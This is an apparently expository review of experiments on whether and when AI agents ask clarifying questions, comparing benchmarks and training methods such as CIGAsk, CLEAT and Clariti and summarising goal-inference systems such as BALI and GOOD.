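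| Description of the person | Questions in 300 trials | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Busy | 124 | 16.7 points |

With the busy person, the agent asked 124 questions and gained 0.13 points per question. With the person who was waiting, it asked 142 more and gained another 8.9 points, or 0.06 per additional question. The agent evidently dropped many of its less useful questions first, as it should according to the theory. It averaged 0.99 questions per trial on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting person, and 0.22 on benign tasks with the busy one.

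But besides describing a person, the first prompt told the agent not to guess, and the third told it to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The experiment therefore shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5 follows instructions about how much to ask. It doesn't show whether the model would work out by itself that someone is busy.

### Faulty questions

To find out what went wrong with the questions, Pu and colleagues had a language model review every trial in which an agent asked something. It looked for seven kinds of fault:

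- badly worded questions, including vague ones and several questions rolled into one
- questions about the wrong thing
- failure to use a correct answer
- too many questions
- too few questions
- questions at the wrong time or in an unhelpful order
- misunderstanding the reply

Bad wording was the most common fault, found in 97% of GPT-5.2's trials and 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Most of these cases were compound questions. It's debatable whether those are a fault, since one message with three questions interrupts a person only once. A simulated user can answer all three parts without effort, so this test can't show whether compound questions are a problem for real people.

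GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its trials with questions, the highest share, and Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%. When Pu and colleagues looked only at trials that failed, the average share with too few questions rose from 26% to 48%, and the share with questions about the wrong thing rose from 41% to 58%. Poor questions may have caused those failures, but hard tasks could also have led to both.

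### Newer models

The developers of all five models have since replaced them. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including the later GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 263 pairs of tasks. One task in each pair is sound, and the other is the same except for a single flaw, such as a missing detail, a contradiction or a tool that fails halfway through. An agent passes a pair only if it goes ahead with the sound task and refuses or asks for clarification on the flawed one, so an agent that always stops or never stops scores zero.

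Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 models passed fewer than half. Some agents noticed the problem too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, they cancelled the flight, then found no suitable replacement and reported that the rebooking had failed. Missing and ambiguous details are only two of the eight kinds of flaw, and agents get as much credit for refusing as for asking a question. The scores therefore show that these models still had trouble noticing a problem in time, but don't change LHAW's estimates of how much an answer helps.

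Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, gave smaller open models planning puzzles in which a person had unstated goals. When told only to name all the goals, none of the models asked a question, although that prompt did little to encourage it. Qwen3.5-27B, generally the strongest, identified 44% to 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of puzzle. In some types, the models did much better when prompted to question a simulated person first.

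### Asking about code

Programming is a good area for studying whether agents notice missing information, because even a long bug report can lack an essential fact. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took 500 reports from SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems that human reviewers had judged to be clear. They had GPT-4o shorten each report, removing much of its detail, and gave the original to a simulated user.

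In the main experiment, the prompt required agents to ask the simulated user questions. Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. Two models from 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, reached about 80% and 54% of theirs. The simulated user knew which files needed changing, which someone reporting a bug often wouldn't, but Claude Sonnet 4 obtained that information in only 12% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded more often when it asked than when it had a shortened report and nobody to ask, but it also took more steps, averaging 75 instead of 65.

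Vijayvargiya and colleagues then made asking optional and gave each agent either a full or a shortened report. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the full ones. When the prompt stressed that asking was critical to success, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. But Qwen 3 Coder, also from 2025, never asked under any of the three prompts, and Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 93% of the full reports when strongly encouraged.

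This experiment counted only questions asked in the first three turns. An agent that read the code for several turns before asking would have counted as missing the gap, even though reading first can be the better strategy. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code before asking and needed four questions on average. Qwen 3 Coder asked immediately and needed six to get about the same amount of new information, partly because it asked for things it could have found in the code. DeepSeek-V2, from 2024, often asked about implementation details that the person was unlikely to know.

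### When the answer arrives

Exploring first has a drawback if the agent builds on a wrong assumption before it asks. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured this effect on 84 of LHAW's tasks. They disabled the asking tool and inserted the missing detail themselves, worded as an afterthought from the user ("By the way, ..."). The detail arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the agent normally needed with full instructions. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas only. As before, a task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

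| Missing detail | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early helped agents almost as much as having it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone 30% of the way through a task. One task asked for spreadsheet-ready data, and without further guidance the agents produced JSON, a format meant for programs. An agent that learned early that the person wanted CSV, a simple table format, used the right format from the start. Most agents that learned this halfway through had to discard three to five steps. By 90%, all had finished the job in the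 wrong format.

A missing input does less damage at first. An agent that doesn't know which database table holds the customer records can look through the tables, and what it learns may be useful anyway. This supports asking about the goal before starting and about inputs after a quick search.

Gulati and colleagues go further and conclude that an answer after the halfway point is worse than no answer. Their figures support this only in places. On MCP-Atlas, agents that received a missing input 90% of the way through a task succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never received it. But there were only 28 combinations of task and model, so the difference amounts to about two of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, late information about goals, inputs and constraints was still better than none at every point they tested. The tasks from TheAgentCompany show little about timing, because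 success was at most 29% even with full instructions.

The same researchers also recorded when agents asked questions unprompted, in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany tasks. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average 43% and 50% of the way through, respectively. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The MCP-Atlas results suggest that questions about a missing goal need to come much earlier.

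In LHAW, the three models had asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of trials on tasks from the same benchmark, with the same warning in the prompt. Gulati and colleagues used only seven of the underlying tasks, which may explain some of the difference. A model's rate of asking depends heavily on the details of the test, so a single figure for it is not very reliable.

### Why more rounds can lower reliability

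In LHAW, agents that asked questions usually asked only one or two. A longer exchange gives the agent more information, but it also spreads that information over more messages, and models can handle this badly. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. In later messages, the user explains that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting.

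Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task. Average performance fell from 90% when the models received the whole instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces. Performance dropped even in conversations of two turns. The researchers also ran each conversation repeatedly and compared each model's best and worst results. The best results declined only a little, but the gap between best and worst grew much wider. This suggests that the models could often still do the task, but did it much less consistently.

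The conversations suggest that this happens because the model fills in details missing from the opening request with assumptions and writes a full solution. When more information arrives, it patches that solution instead of starting again, so early mistakes remain in the final answer. By the same reasoning, a round in which the agent only asks a question should do less harm than one in which it also attempts an answer, because there is no faulty solution to build on. Laban and colleagues did not test this directly. Their simulated user kept supplying information whether or not the model asked for it, and the model was not told that more was coming.

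The models in that study went up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but newer models have the same problem. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, 2026) repeated the test on four of the six kinds of task and put the pieces in a logical order. GPT-5.2's score fell from above 90% to 48.5%, and that of DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode fell from 94.7% to 60.8%.

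They blame a mismatch between what people say and what models take them to mean. For example, a model may treat new information as approval of its last answer when the person was correcting it. They argue that larger models can't solve this, because the conversation doesn't contain the information the model needs. That is true of the early turns, but by the end of these conversations the user has revealed everything the task requires.

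As a remedy, they had a second model rewrite the whole conversation as one clear instruction, guided by a few general rules drawn from earlier failures. This raised GPT-5.2's score to 72.6%, recovering a little over half of the loss, which also suggests that much of the problem lies in how the model uses information it already has. An agent may get some of the same benefit by restating the complete goal after its last question and working from that statement.

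In longer exchanges, an agent may also stop asking questions too soon. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 short dialogues based on 1,020 ambiguous requests. Each request appears with six kinds of simulated user: one answers precisely, one refuses to answer, and the others are vague, off-topic, self-contradictory or factually wrong. At each turn, the model has to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering the request.

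| Model | Correct choice, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 64% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 57% | 56% |
| o3 | 72% | 46% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% | 51% | 21% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models increasingly answer too early as a dialogue goes on. That clearly describes Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, which nearly always asked at first but had mostly stopped asking by the third turn. It doesn't fit the top two models well. Under the benchmark's rules, a model should generally answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after any of the other four kinds of reply. Only users who give those four kinds reach the third turn. A model that always asked would therefore be right about two-thirds of the time at turn 2 and nearly always at turns 1 and 3.

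Gemini 2.5 Flash comes close to that pattern. It made the right choice at least 95% of the time with vague, off-topic and contradictory users, but only 49% of the time with precise users and 14.5% with those who refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right about 36% of the time with both precise and refusing users. Both models mostly erred by asking again when they should have gone ahead.

The dialogues are fixed in advance, so asking a better question can't improve the reply. Another question also may not always be the right response to someone who has already gone off topic twice, because many people would by then rather see the agent attempt the task.

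### Known gaps and natural ones

When experimenters remove a detail from a task on purpose, they can run the task with and without it and attribute the difference in results to the missing detail. They can't do this with ordinary requests, because there is usually no record of the complete version. Vijayvargiya and colleagues excluded bug reports that were vague to begin with because, without a verified complete version, they couldn't have known whether an answer had supplied information that was really missing.

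In the paper's comparison, naturally vague reports contained more code, error messages, links and half-finished thoughts than reports GPT-4o had shortened. An agent working from a real report may therefore have more clues and less need to ask.

Real requests are also harder in other ways. LHAW's final tasks omit a detail, whereas people often mention it vaguely. When Pu and colleagues replaced details in the office tasks with phrases such as "the file", Gemini 3 Flash's success rate was 19%, compared with 30% when they deleted the details. An obvious omission seems to prompt more caution than a phrase that sounds complete. The simulated user also has an exact answer ready, but a real person may not have decided, or may answer in ways that simulated users don't.

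Unlike iPrefBench, these tests also give the agent no record of the person's earlier choices, so they can't show when it could have found a preference without asking. The experimenters decide how many tasks have a gap and how serious each gap is, so the results can't show how often an agent in everyday use should stop to ask.

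## Experiments that prompt or train models to ask

The usual way of training a language model encourages it to guess instead of asking. A person or another model compares several replies to the same message, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. When someone wants a table at their usual restaurant, "Done, a table for two at seven" looks more helpful than "How many people are coming?" The question helps only after the person answers it, but the replies are compared before that happens. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* adds that such comparisons tend to reward fluent wording, so a model that does learn to ask often asks safe, generic questions.

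### Imitating dialogues that ask

One remedy is to train a model on examples of good questioning. *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced IN3, a set of 1,369 tasks. GPT-4 generated the tasks from human-written examples and suggested which were vague, what details they lacked and how important each missing detail was. Human annotators then revised the suggestions. For example, "Locate the best yoga class in my city" doesn't name the city, which is essential, or define "best", which matters less.

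Two copies of GPT-4 turned the 1,261 training tasks into dialogues. One played the person, sometimes curt and sometimes talkative. The other had the list of missing details. In each round it asked about one detail and offered a few possible answers, and it finished with a summary of everything the person wanted. Qian and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, to reproduce the second copy's side of these dialogues, and called the result Mistral-Interact.

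Undergraduates then discussed the 108 test tasks with Mistral-Interact and with other models of the time.

| | Mistral-7B | GPT-4 | Mistral-Interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly whether the task was vague | 49% | 82% | 85% |
| Asked about the most important missing details | 68% | 75% | 72% |
| Included the person's wishes in the summary | 91% | 100% | 96% |
| Rounds per conversation | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
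| Details asked about per round | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

Mistral-Interact found missing details about as well as GPT-4, but took more rounds because it had learned to ask about one thing at a time. It judged whether tasks were vague with 85% accuracy, but a model that called every task vague would score 88%, because 95 of the 108 test tasks are vague.

Qian and colleagues also gave ten of the tasks to an agent running on GPT-4, first in their vague form and then as summarized by Mistral-Interact. The share of subtasks that the user considered unnecessary fell from 22% to 2%. The comparison supports giving agents a clear goal, but the researchers did not measure whether the agent completed more tasks.

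Training a model to imitate example dialogues does not always teach it to ask for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, on about 1,300 example dialogues. The trained model answered financial questions better than before, but never asked for clarification on the 1,952 test questions.

### Scoring a reply by what follows it

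CollabLLM (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each possible reply in training by how the conversation turns out, using a simulated user to continue it from that point. Suppose a correct booking scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and two people is the right party size 70% of the time. Booking for two without asking scores 0.7 on average, while asking first scores close to 1 because the simulated user supplies the number. The question looks worse than the guess only when each is judged as a single reply.

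CollabLLM also included testing with people. To compare training methods, *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied CollabLLM's kind of reward to Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. The share of IN3 tasks on which the model correctly chose whether to ask or go ahead rose only from 65.7% to 67.9%. On AskMind, a set of problems with a necessary fact removed, correct answers rose from 38.7% to 44.8%. This version learned from a fixed set of simulated conversations, so it could not practise on the situations its new behaviour created.

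A score for the whole conversation also doesn't show which question helped. If an agent asks three questions and then books the right table, all three get credit, even if two were pointless.

### Rewarding the information a question obtains

Li and colleagues designed CIGAsk to give each question its own score. They trained it mainly on PACIFIC, a set of questions about companies' financial tables, 16% of which are ambiguous. One asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", a tax figure, when the table lists one value for 2018 and another for 2019. GPT-4o played the user, who knew which year was meant. The reward for one attempt has three parts:

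reward = *F* + 0.3 × (*IG* added up over the questions asked) + *B*

*F* measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct one, from 0 to 1. *IG* is the information gained from one reply:

*IG* = ln *P*(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln *P*(correct answer | same conversation without the reply)

A copy of the model that stays fixed during training supplies the probabilities, and *IG* is limited to the range from −0.5 to 2. *B* depends on a label in the data that marks each request as ambiguous or clear:

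| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

Suppose the fixed copy gives the correct figure a probability of 0.2 without a reply. The model asks "Which period are you asking about?", the user says 2019, and the probability rises to 0.8. Then *IG* = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which adds 0.42 to the reward. If the final answer is correct, the total is 1 + 0.42 + 0.3 = 1.72. If the model instead asks "Could you provide more context?", the user repeats the request and the probability stays at 0.2. *IG* is then zero, and if the model answers wrongly, the total is 0.3. If the model guesses without asking, it earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for a correct answer and −0.3 for a wrong one.

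The model makes five attempts at each request, and training compares each attempt's *F* and *B* with the average of the five instead of using these totals directly. The comparison affects the credit for everything the model wrote in that attempt. *IG* affects the credit only for the question that earned it, so a good question gets credit even if the model then misreads the table.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the reward to see what each contributed to the 7B model:

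| Version | Answer score (*F*) | *F* after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87% | 26% |
| Without *B* | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17% | 4% |
| Without *IG* | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76% | 17% |
| Without either | 0.683 | 0.657 | 9% | 4% |

*B* mostly determines when the model asks, and *IG* makes its questions more useful. Imitation alone gave an answer score of 0.581, so nearly half of the total improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning on the final answer. Each figure comes from a single training run.

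The table shows that this model asked about 26% of clear requests. If only 16% of the test requests are ambiguous, about six in ten of the requests it asked about needed no question. The same method worked better with Gemma-2-9B, which asked about 81% of ambiguous requests and 3% of clear ones.

The fixed copy was also important, since the answer score was only 0.607 when the model being trained supplied the probabilities itself. The simulated user mattered too, because a misleading reply can make a good question look worthless. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3B model whose replies matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases they checked, the trained agent asked clarifying questions on just 46% of ambiguous requests.

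### A clarifier that works alongside an agent

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a similar idea to tau-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The researchers left the main agent unchanged and trained a separate model, Qwen3-1.7B, to ask questions. After each of the agent's tool calls, this clarifier reads the result and either asks the simulated user a question or stays silent.

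The clarifier's reward is the increase in the probability of the user's true goal, as written in the test data, after a question and reply. Asking nothing earns zero, and an irrelevant exchange can lower the probability, so the clarifier can learn to stay silent without any labels for ambiguity. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. If it had revealed them more freely, the clarifier could have earned the reward by asking vague questions.

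The researchers trained it on retail tasks and tested it with five agents on 115 other retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. That average gives the two domains equal weight, and the airline tasks improved more, so the gain is only about 2.6 points when every task counts equally.

With Qwen3-8B as the agent, the trained clarifier raised success from 15.4% to 17.8%. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another language model rated as good, success fell to 13.2%, worse than with no clarifier. This agent succeeded only 18% of the time even when it had the complete request from the start, so better questions could not have helped it much.

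In another test, the researchers forced the clarifier to ask questions and varied the maximum number. Success peaked at over 21% with an intermediate limit, then levelled off or fell. The researchers suggest that an agent can find it easier to receive information piece by piece than all at once. Laban and colleagues found the opposite in their tests of split instructions. A difference of three points here is also only about five tasks.

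### Comparing the same task with and without a question

Huang and colleagues instead trained their system, CLEAT, on the difference a question makes to the result. They stop a simulated task at some point and continue it several times from there. In some continuations the agent first asks about a particular detail, and in others it proceeds in its own way, which may include asking something else. The estimated value of the question is

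value = average result after asking − average result when proceeding

Suppose an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. It picks the right one in both continuations where it asks about the person's arrival deadline, and in one of the two where it doesn't. The deadline question scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A question about the preferred airline would score zero, because the answer wouldn't help the agent choose between the flights.

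This measure differs from the value of information in decision theory because it counts the benefit to the actual agent, including the effect of its mistakes. If the agent asks about a deadline and then ignores the answer, the question is worth nothing. As training improves the agent, the value of the same question may rise because the agent uses answers better, or fall because it does better without them.

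Continuing every task several times would be impossible in normal use, so a small second model, the controller, learns to predict the value. A fixed language model lists up to six details that might be missing. The controller scores each one, and the agent asks about the highest-scoring detail if its predicted value is above zero. During training, the controller also helps choose which questions to try, while the agent learns from the actual results.

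Huang and colleagues compared several ways of training Qwen3-4B. Travel is a simulated planning task in which the person reveals preferences gradually.

| Source of the training signal | IN3: right decision to ask or proceed | IN3: missing details obtained | AskMind: correct answers | Travel: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.7% | 54.3% | 38.7% | 26.7% |
| Example dialogues | 77.5% | 63.2% | 43.9% | 50.5% |
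| Final result only | 66.1% | 53.7% | 39.7% | 42.3% |
| Later conversation (CollabLLM) | 67.9% | 56.4% | 44.8% | not given |
| Information gain (tau-bench clarifier's reward) | 66.7% | 53.7% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Value of asking (CLEAT) | 84.0% | 67.6% | 48.4% | 63.7% |

CLEAT did best in every column, although its developers adapted and ran the competing methods. Its 83.95% on IN3 is below the 88% that an agent would get by always asking, but that agent would get every clear task wrong. CLEAT asked on 85.6% of the vague tasks, which implies that it correctly went ahead on about 72% of the clear ones. Its IN3 score is not directly comparable with Mistral-Interact's 85%, because Qian and colleagues scored each model's stated judgement and Huang and colleagues scored whether the agent actually asked.

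The researchers also tried using estimated information gain to choose which questions to explore in training. On the airline tasks of tau²-bench, the successor to tau-bench, that version succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 35% for the normal version and 27% for one with no guidance, possibly because informative questions used up turns the agent needed for the task.

CLEAT's formula can subtract a penalty for each question, but the researchers set it to zero wherever a benchmark did not specify one. An agent trained without a penalty should ask whenever it expects any benefit, even if the person would rather not be interrupted.

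### Rewarding questions that matter and that people can answer

Repeating a task many times from the same point takes a lot of compute when each attempt involves reading and changing a large program. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) measured in advance which kinds of missing information reduced a coding agent's performance most, and built the results into the reward.

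One study sorted the information missing from real bug reports into six categories, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. GPT-5 then rewrote complete reports to remove information from one to three of these categories. On 700 of the shortened reports, an agent's success rate was 23.7%, compared with 43.8% on the full versions.

They divided this effect among the categories using Shapley values. A category's Shapley value is its average contribution across every order in which the categories could be added. Suppose there are only two categories, and error information raises the predicted success rate by 20 points when added first and by 10 points when added after expected behaviour. Its Shapley value is then 15 points. In the study, error information had the highest value, at 0.183, followed by details of how to implement the fix, at 0.098. Expected behaviour had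 a value of 0.057.

The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. The figures also average the size of each effect regardless of its direction, so a high value does not prove that having the information helped. The researchers conclude that the most common gaps are not the most damaging ones, but their table and text disagree on how common two of the gaps are. In the table, error information is missing from 65% of vague reports and expected behaviour from 33%, while the text swaps the two percentages.

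Next, they looked at which questions a person could answer, counting a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about things the person could see or copy, such as an error trace or a version number. Unanswerable ones were about the program's inner workings, such as the order in which its components run.

They trained Qwen3-8B, first on examples and then with a reward that averages four scores for a set of questions:

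- the share that the report does not already answer
- the share that are not generic or repetitive
- the share that the person can answer
- the average importance of the information requested, based on the Shapley values

A set of questions that fails one of these checks scores zero on that check and all later ones. Each score is a share or an average, so adding a weak question lowers the reward, which encourages short lists.

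The resulting model, Clariti, asks all its questions in one round before a coding agent starts work. The researchers tested it on 250 shortened reports, with answers taken from the full versions.

| Who asks | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, full report | 41.6% | 0 |

Clariti recovered three-quarters of the success lost to missing information. It solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, but it asked fewer questions for each additional task solved, about 21 compared with GPT-5's 39. Only 37% of its questions were answerable, the same share as GPT-5's.

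Training without the answerability score reduced success to 24.4%, a much larger drop than its effect on the questions would suggest. In that version, 34% of questions were answerable, about the same as for GPT-5 nano, whose questions led to 29.6% success. The model trained only on examples solved just 24.2% of tasks, even though 38% of its questions were answerable, a higher share than for all but one of the versions trained with all or part of the reward. It asked half as many questions as Clariti, so the number of useful answers may matter more than the share of questions that are answerable.

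### Prompting without training

People who use a model through a company's servers usually cannot retrain it, but they can change its instructions. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) starts from a problem with asking an agent how confident it is. Low confidence may mean that the request is unclear, in which case the agent should ask, or that the task is hard, in which case asking the person may not help.

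Matsnev's prompt therefore has the agent give two ratings at every step. Before choosing an action, the agent rates its uncertainty about the request from 0 (the goal is fully specified) to 1 (critical details are missing), and it must ask for clarification if the rating is 0.5 or more. After choosing an action, it separately rates its confidence in that action.

To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in a simulated online shop and a simulated household. The baseline below is a prompt that requests a single confidence rating. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about with the share of its clarifying questions that were warranted.

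| Model | Shop, one rating | Shop, two ratings | Household, one rating | Household, two ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Separating the ratings helped in nine of the ten cases. But an agent that always asks scores 0.67 when half the requests are incomplete, and only GLM-4.7 beat that score on the shopping requests. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on about a tenth of the incomplete shopping requests, and most of its clarifying questions were in response to complete ones.

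Better decisions about asking did not lead to more completed tasks. Across all the models and five sets of tasks, average success was 28.6% with one rating and 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents spending their reasoning on whether the request is clear instead of on the task, but did not test whether more reasoning would fix it. The average drop is small enough to be partly chance, but some individual changes were large. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's success on the household tasks fell from 54% to 23%.

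### Learning when to ask and what to ask

The prompt addresses only the decision to ask. When an agent requested clarification on an incomplete task, Matsnev's test revealed the entire original request, so the wording and subject of the question made no difference. The training methods differ in how they handle the two skills:

| Method | What teaches it when to ask | What teaches it what to ask |
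|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Interact | Examples of vague and clear tasks | Lists of missing details |
| CollabLLM | Result of the later conversation | Result of the later conversation |
| CIGAsk | Labels for ambiguous requests | Probability of the correct answer |
| Tau-bench clarifier | Zero reward for silence | Probability of the person's goal |
| CLEAT | Results with and without asking | The same results, for each detail |
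| Clariti | No direct signal | Importance and answerability |

CIGAsk gives the clearest evidence that these are separate skills, because removing one part of its reward mainly damaged one of them. It also depends most on labelled data, and someone has to decide which requests count as ambiguous. CLEAT learns both skills from results, but its training must return to the same moment with the same person, which is possible only in simulation. Clariti sometimes asks nothing when every likely question looks poor, but its training never directly compares asking with going ahead without asking.

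### Longer tasks and stronger models

CIGAsk's reward requires one short correct answer whose probability a model can calculate, but a coding task may have many correct solutions, and a travel plan may be good in several ways. The tau-bench clarifier avoids this problem by using the probability of the person's goal instead. This requires a written statement of the goal, which a real person who gives an incomplete request has not supplied.

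In longer tasks, an agent also has more chances to fail after getting a good answer. CLEAT raised Qwen3-4B's success on tau²-bench from 24% to 35% in the airline tasks, from 21% to 33% in retail and from 20% to 25% in telecoms, but the trained agent still failed about two-thirds or more of the tasks. In the airline tasks, an untrained agent that asked whenever its uncertainty passed a tuned threshold did nearly as well, at 33%.

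CLEAT improved AskMind accuracy across the small range of model sizes that Huang and colleagues tested, adding 5 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 10 at 4 billion and 5 at 8 billion. However, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, without special training, beat the 4-billion-parameter CLEAT model in three of ten settings. On a puzzle in which the agent works out a hidden story by asking questions, the larger model scored 50% and the CLEAT model 30%.

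A small trained clarifier can also help stronger agents. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent on tau-bench, it raised success from 33.3% to 39.7%. But an untrained Qwen3-8B clarifier raised it to 39.6%, so for this agent training mainly cut the number of questions, from 2.7 to 0.7 per task. Similarly, Clariti had about the same success as GPT-5 but asked fewer questions.

The models trained to ask questions in these experiments had at most nine billion parameters. A much larger model may already be able to identify which details matter and need training only on when to interrupt the user. GPT-5.1's results in the simulated shop suggest that a model does not learn when to interrupt just by being larger.

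## Experiments on summarising past interactions

Researchers have tested summaries of past interactions on records ranging from a few minutes of shared cooking to four simulated months of daily use. A summary used within a single task only has to capture what the person wants now, but when an agent works across sessions, it also has to work out which parts of an earlier session apply to the new one.

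### One sentence about a meal

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a system for a robot that takes turns with a person as they cook together. It is designed for people who state only a loose preference, such as "something sweet and healthy". After each of the person's actions, a language model summarises the preferences and actions so far in one sentence. The sentence names the likely dish, the stage of preparation, the ingredients in use and sensible next steps, so that one ambiguous action doesn't mislead the robot.

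The model then lists dishes the person might be making and scores how well each fits the evidence. It repeats this at every step, dropping dishes that no longer fit and adding new ones. The robot plans a few actions ahead and chooses the next action that would help most with the dishes still on the list.

BALI asks a question when

*H* / log *n* > *C*

Here *H* is the entropy of the robot's beliefs about the dish, a measure of uncertainty; *n* is the number of candidate dishes; and *C* is the current penalty for interrupting. The left side runs from 0, when the robot is certain, to 1, when all the dishes are equally likely. For four candidates with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.68. *C* jumps after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which discourages two questions in quick succession. The robot picks the question with the largest expected information gain.

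Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated sessions covering 30 recipes that the robot did not know in advance. The first two columns give the share of steps at which the robot had the right dish.

| System | Ranked first | In top three | Mistaken steps per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.4% | 87.3% | 13.1 |
| Person's actions alone | 49.8% | 87.3% | 11.8 |
| BALI without questions | 57.5% | 98.1% | 4.9 |
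| BALI with questions, Phi-4-mini | 75.2% | 98.8% | 4.1 |
| BALI with questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.9% | 98.9% | 3.1 |

When it asked no questions, BALI put the right dish first only slightly more often than the language model alone, but it made less than half as many mistakes. A robot that knows the dish is one of three can often find a step that suits all three. Asking an average of 1.9 questions raised the share of correct first choices by about 20 percentage points. The experiment didn't test BALI without its one-sentence summary, so it doesn't show how much the summary contributes.

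Ghose and colleagues also report that, when the robot asked questions, its last wrong guess came 6 to 7% of the way through a session. That figure can't be right if the robot's first choice was wrong at more than a fifth of all steps. The simulated people never made mistakes or changed their minds, and only three trials involved real people. In one of those trials, the person asked for something quick and began making a smoothie, but the robot started blending when it should have been fetching more ingredients.

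### A changing list of goals

People also change what they ask for as they talk. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow that to a vanilla cake for 12, and then add that it must contain no dairy. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called GOOD that keeps a list of possible sets of goals, written in plain language. After each exchange, a language model adds candidates, including likely goals the person has not mentioned, and removes those the conversation has ruled out or the agent has achieved.

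The model ranks the candidates by comparing them in pairs and judging which is likelier given the conversation. The winner gets two winning points and the loser gets two losing points. If both seem likely, each gets a win, and if both seem unlikely, each gets a loss. A candidate's score is its share of winning points, so one that wins three comparisons and loses one scores 6/8, or 0.75. The agent acts on candidates that have high scores based on enough comparisons, and may ask about the others.

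These scores are win rates, though Ma and colleagues use them as probabilities. Two candidates can therefore both score 0.75 even if only one of them can be true. The scores are still useful for ranking the candidates.

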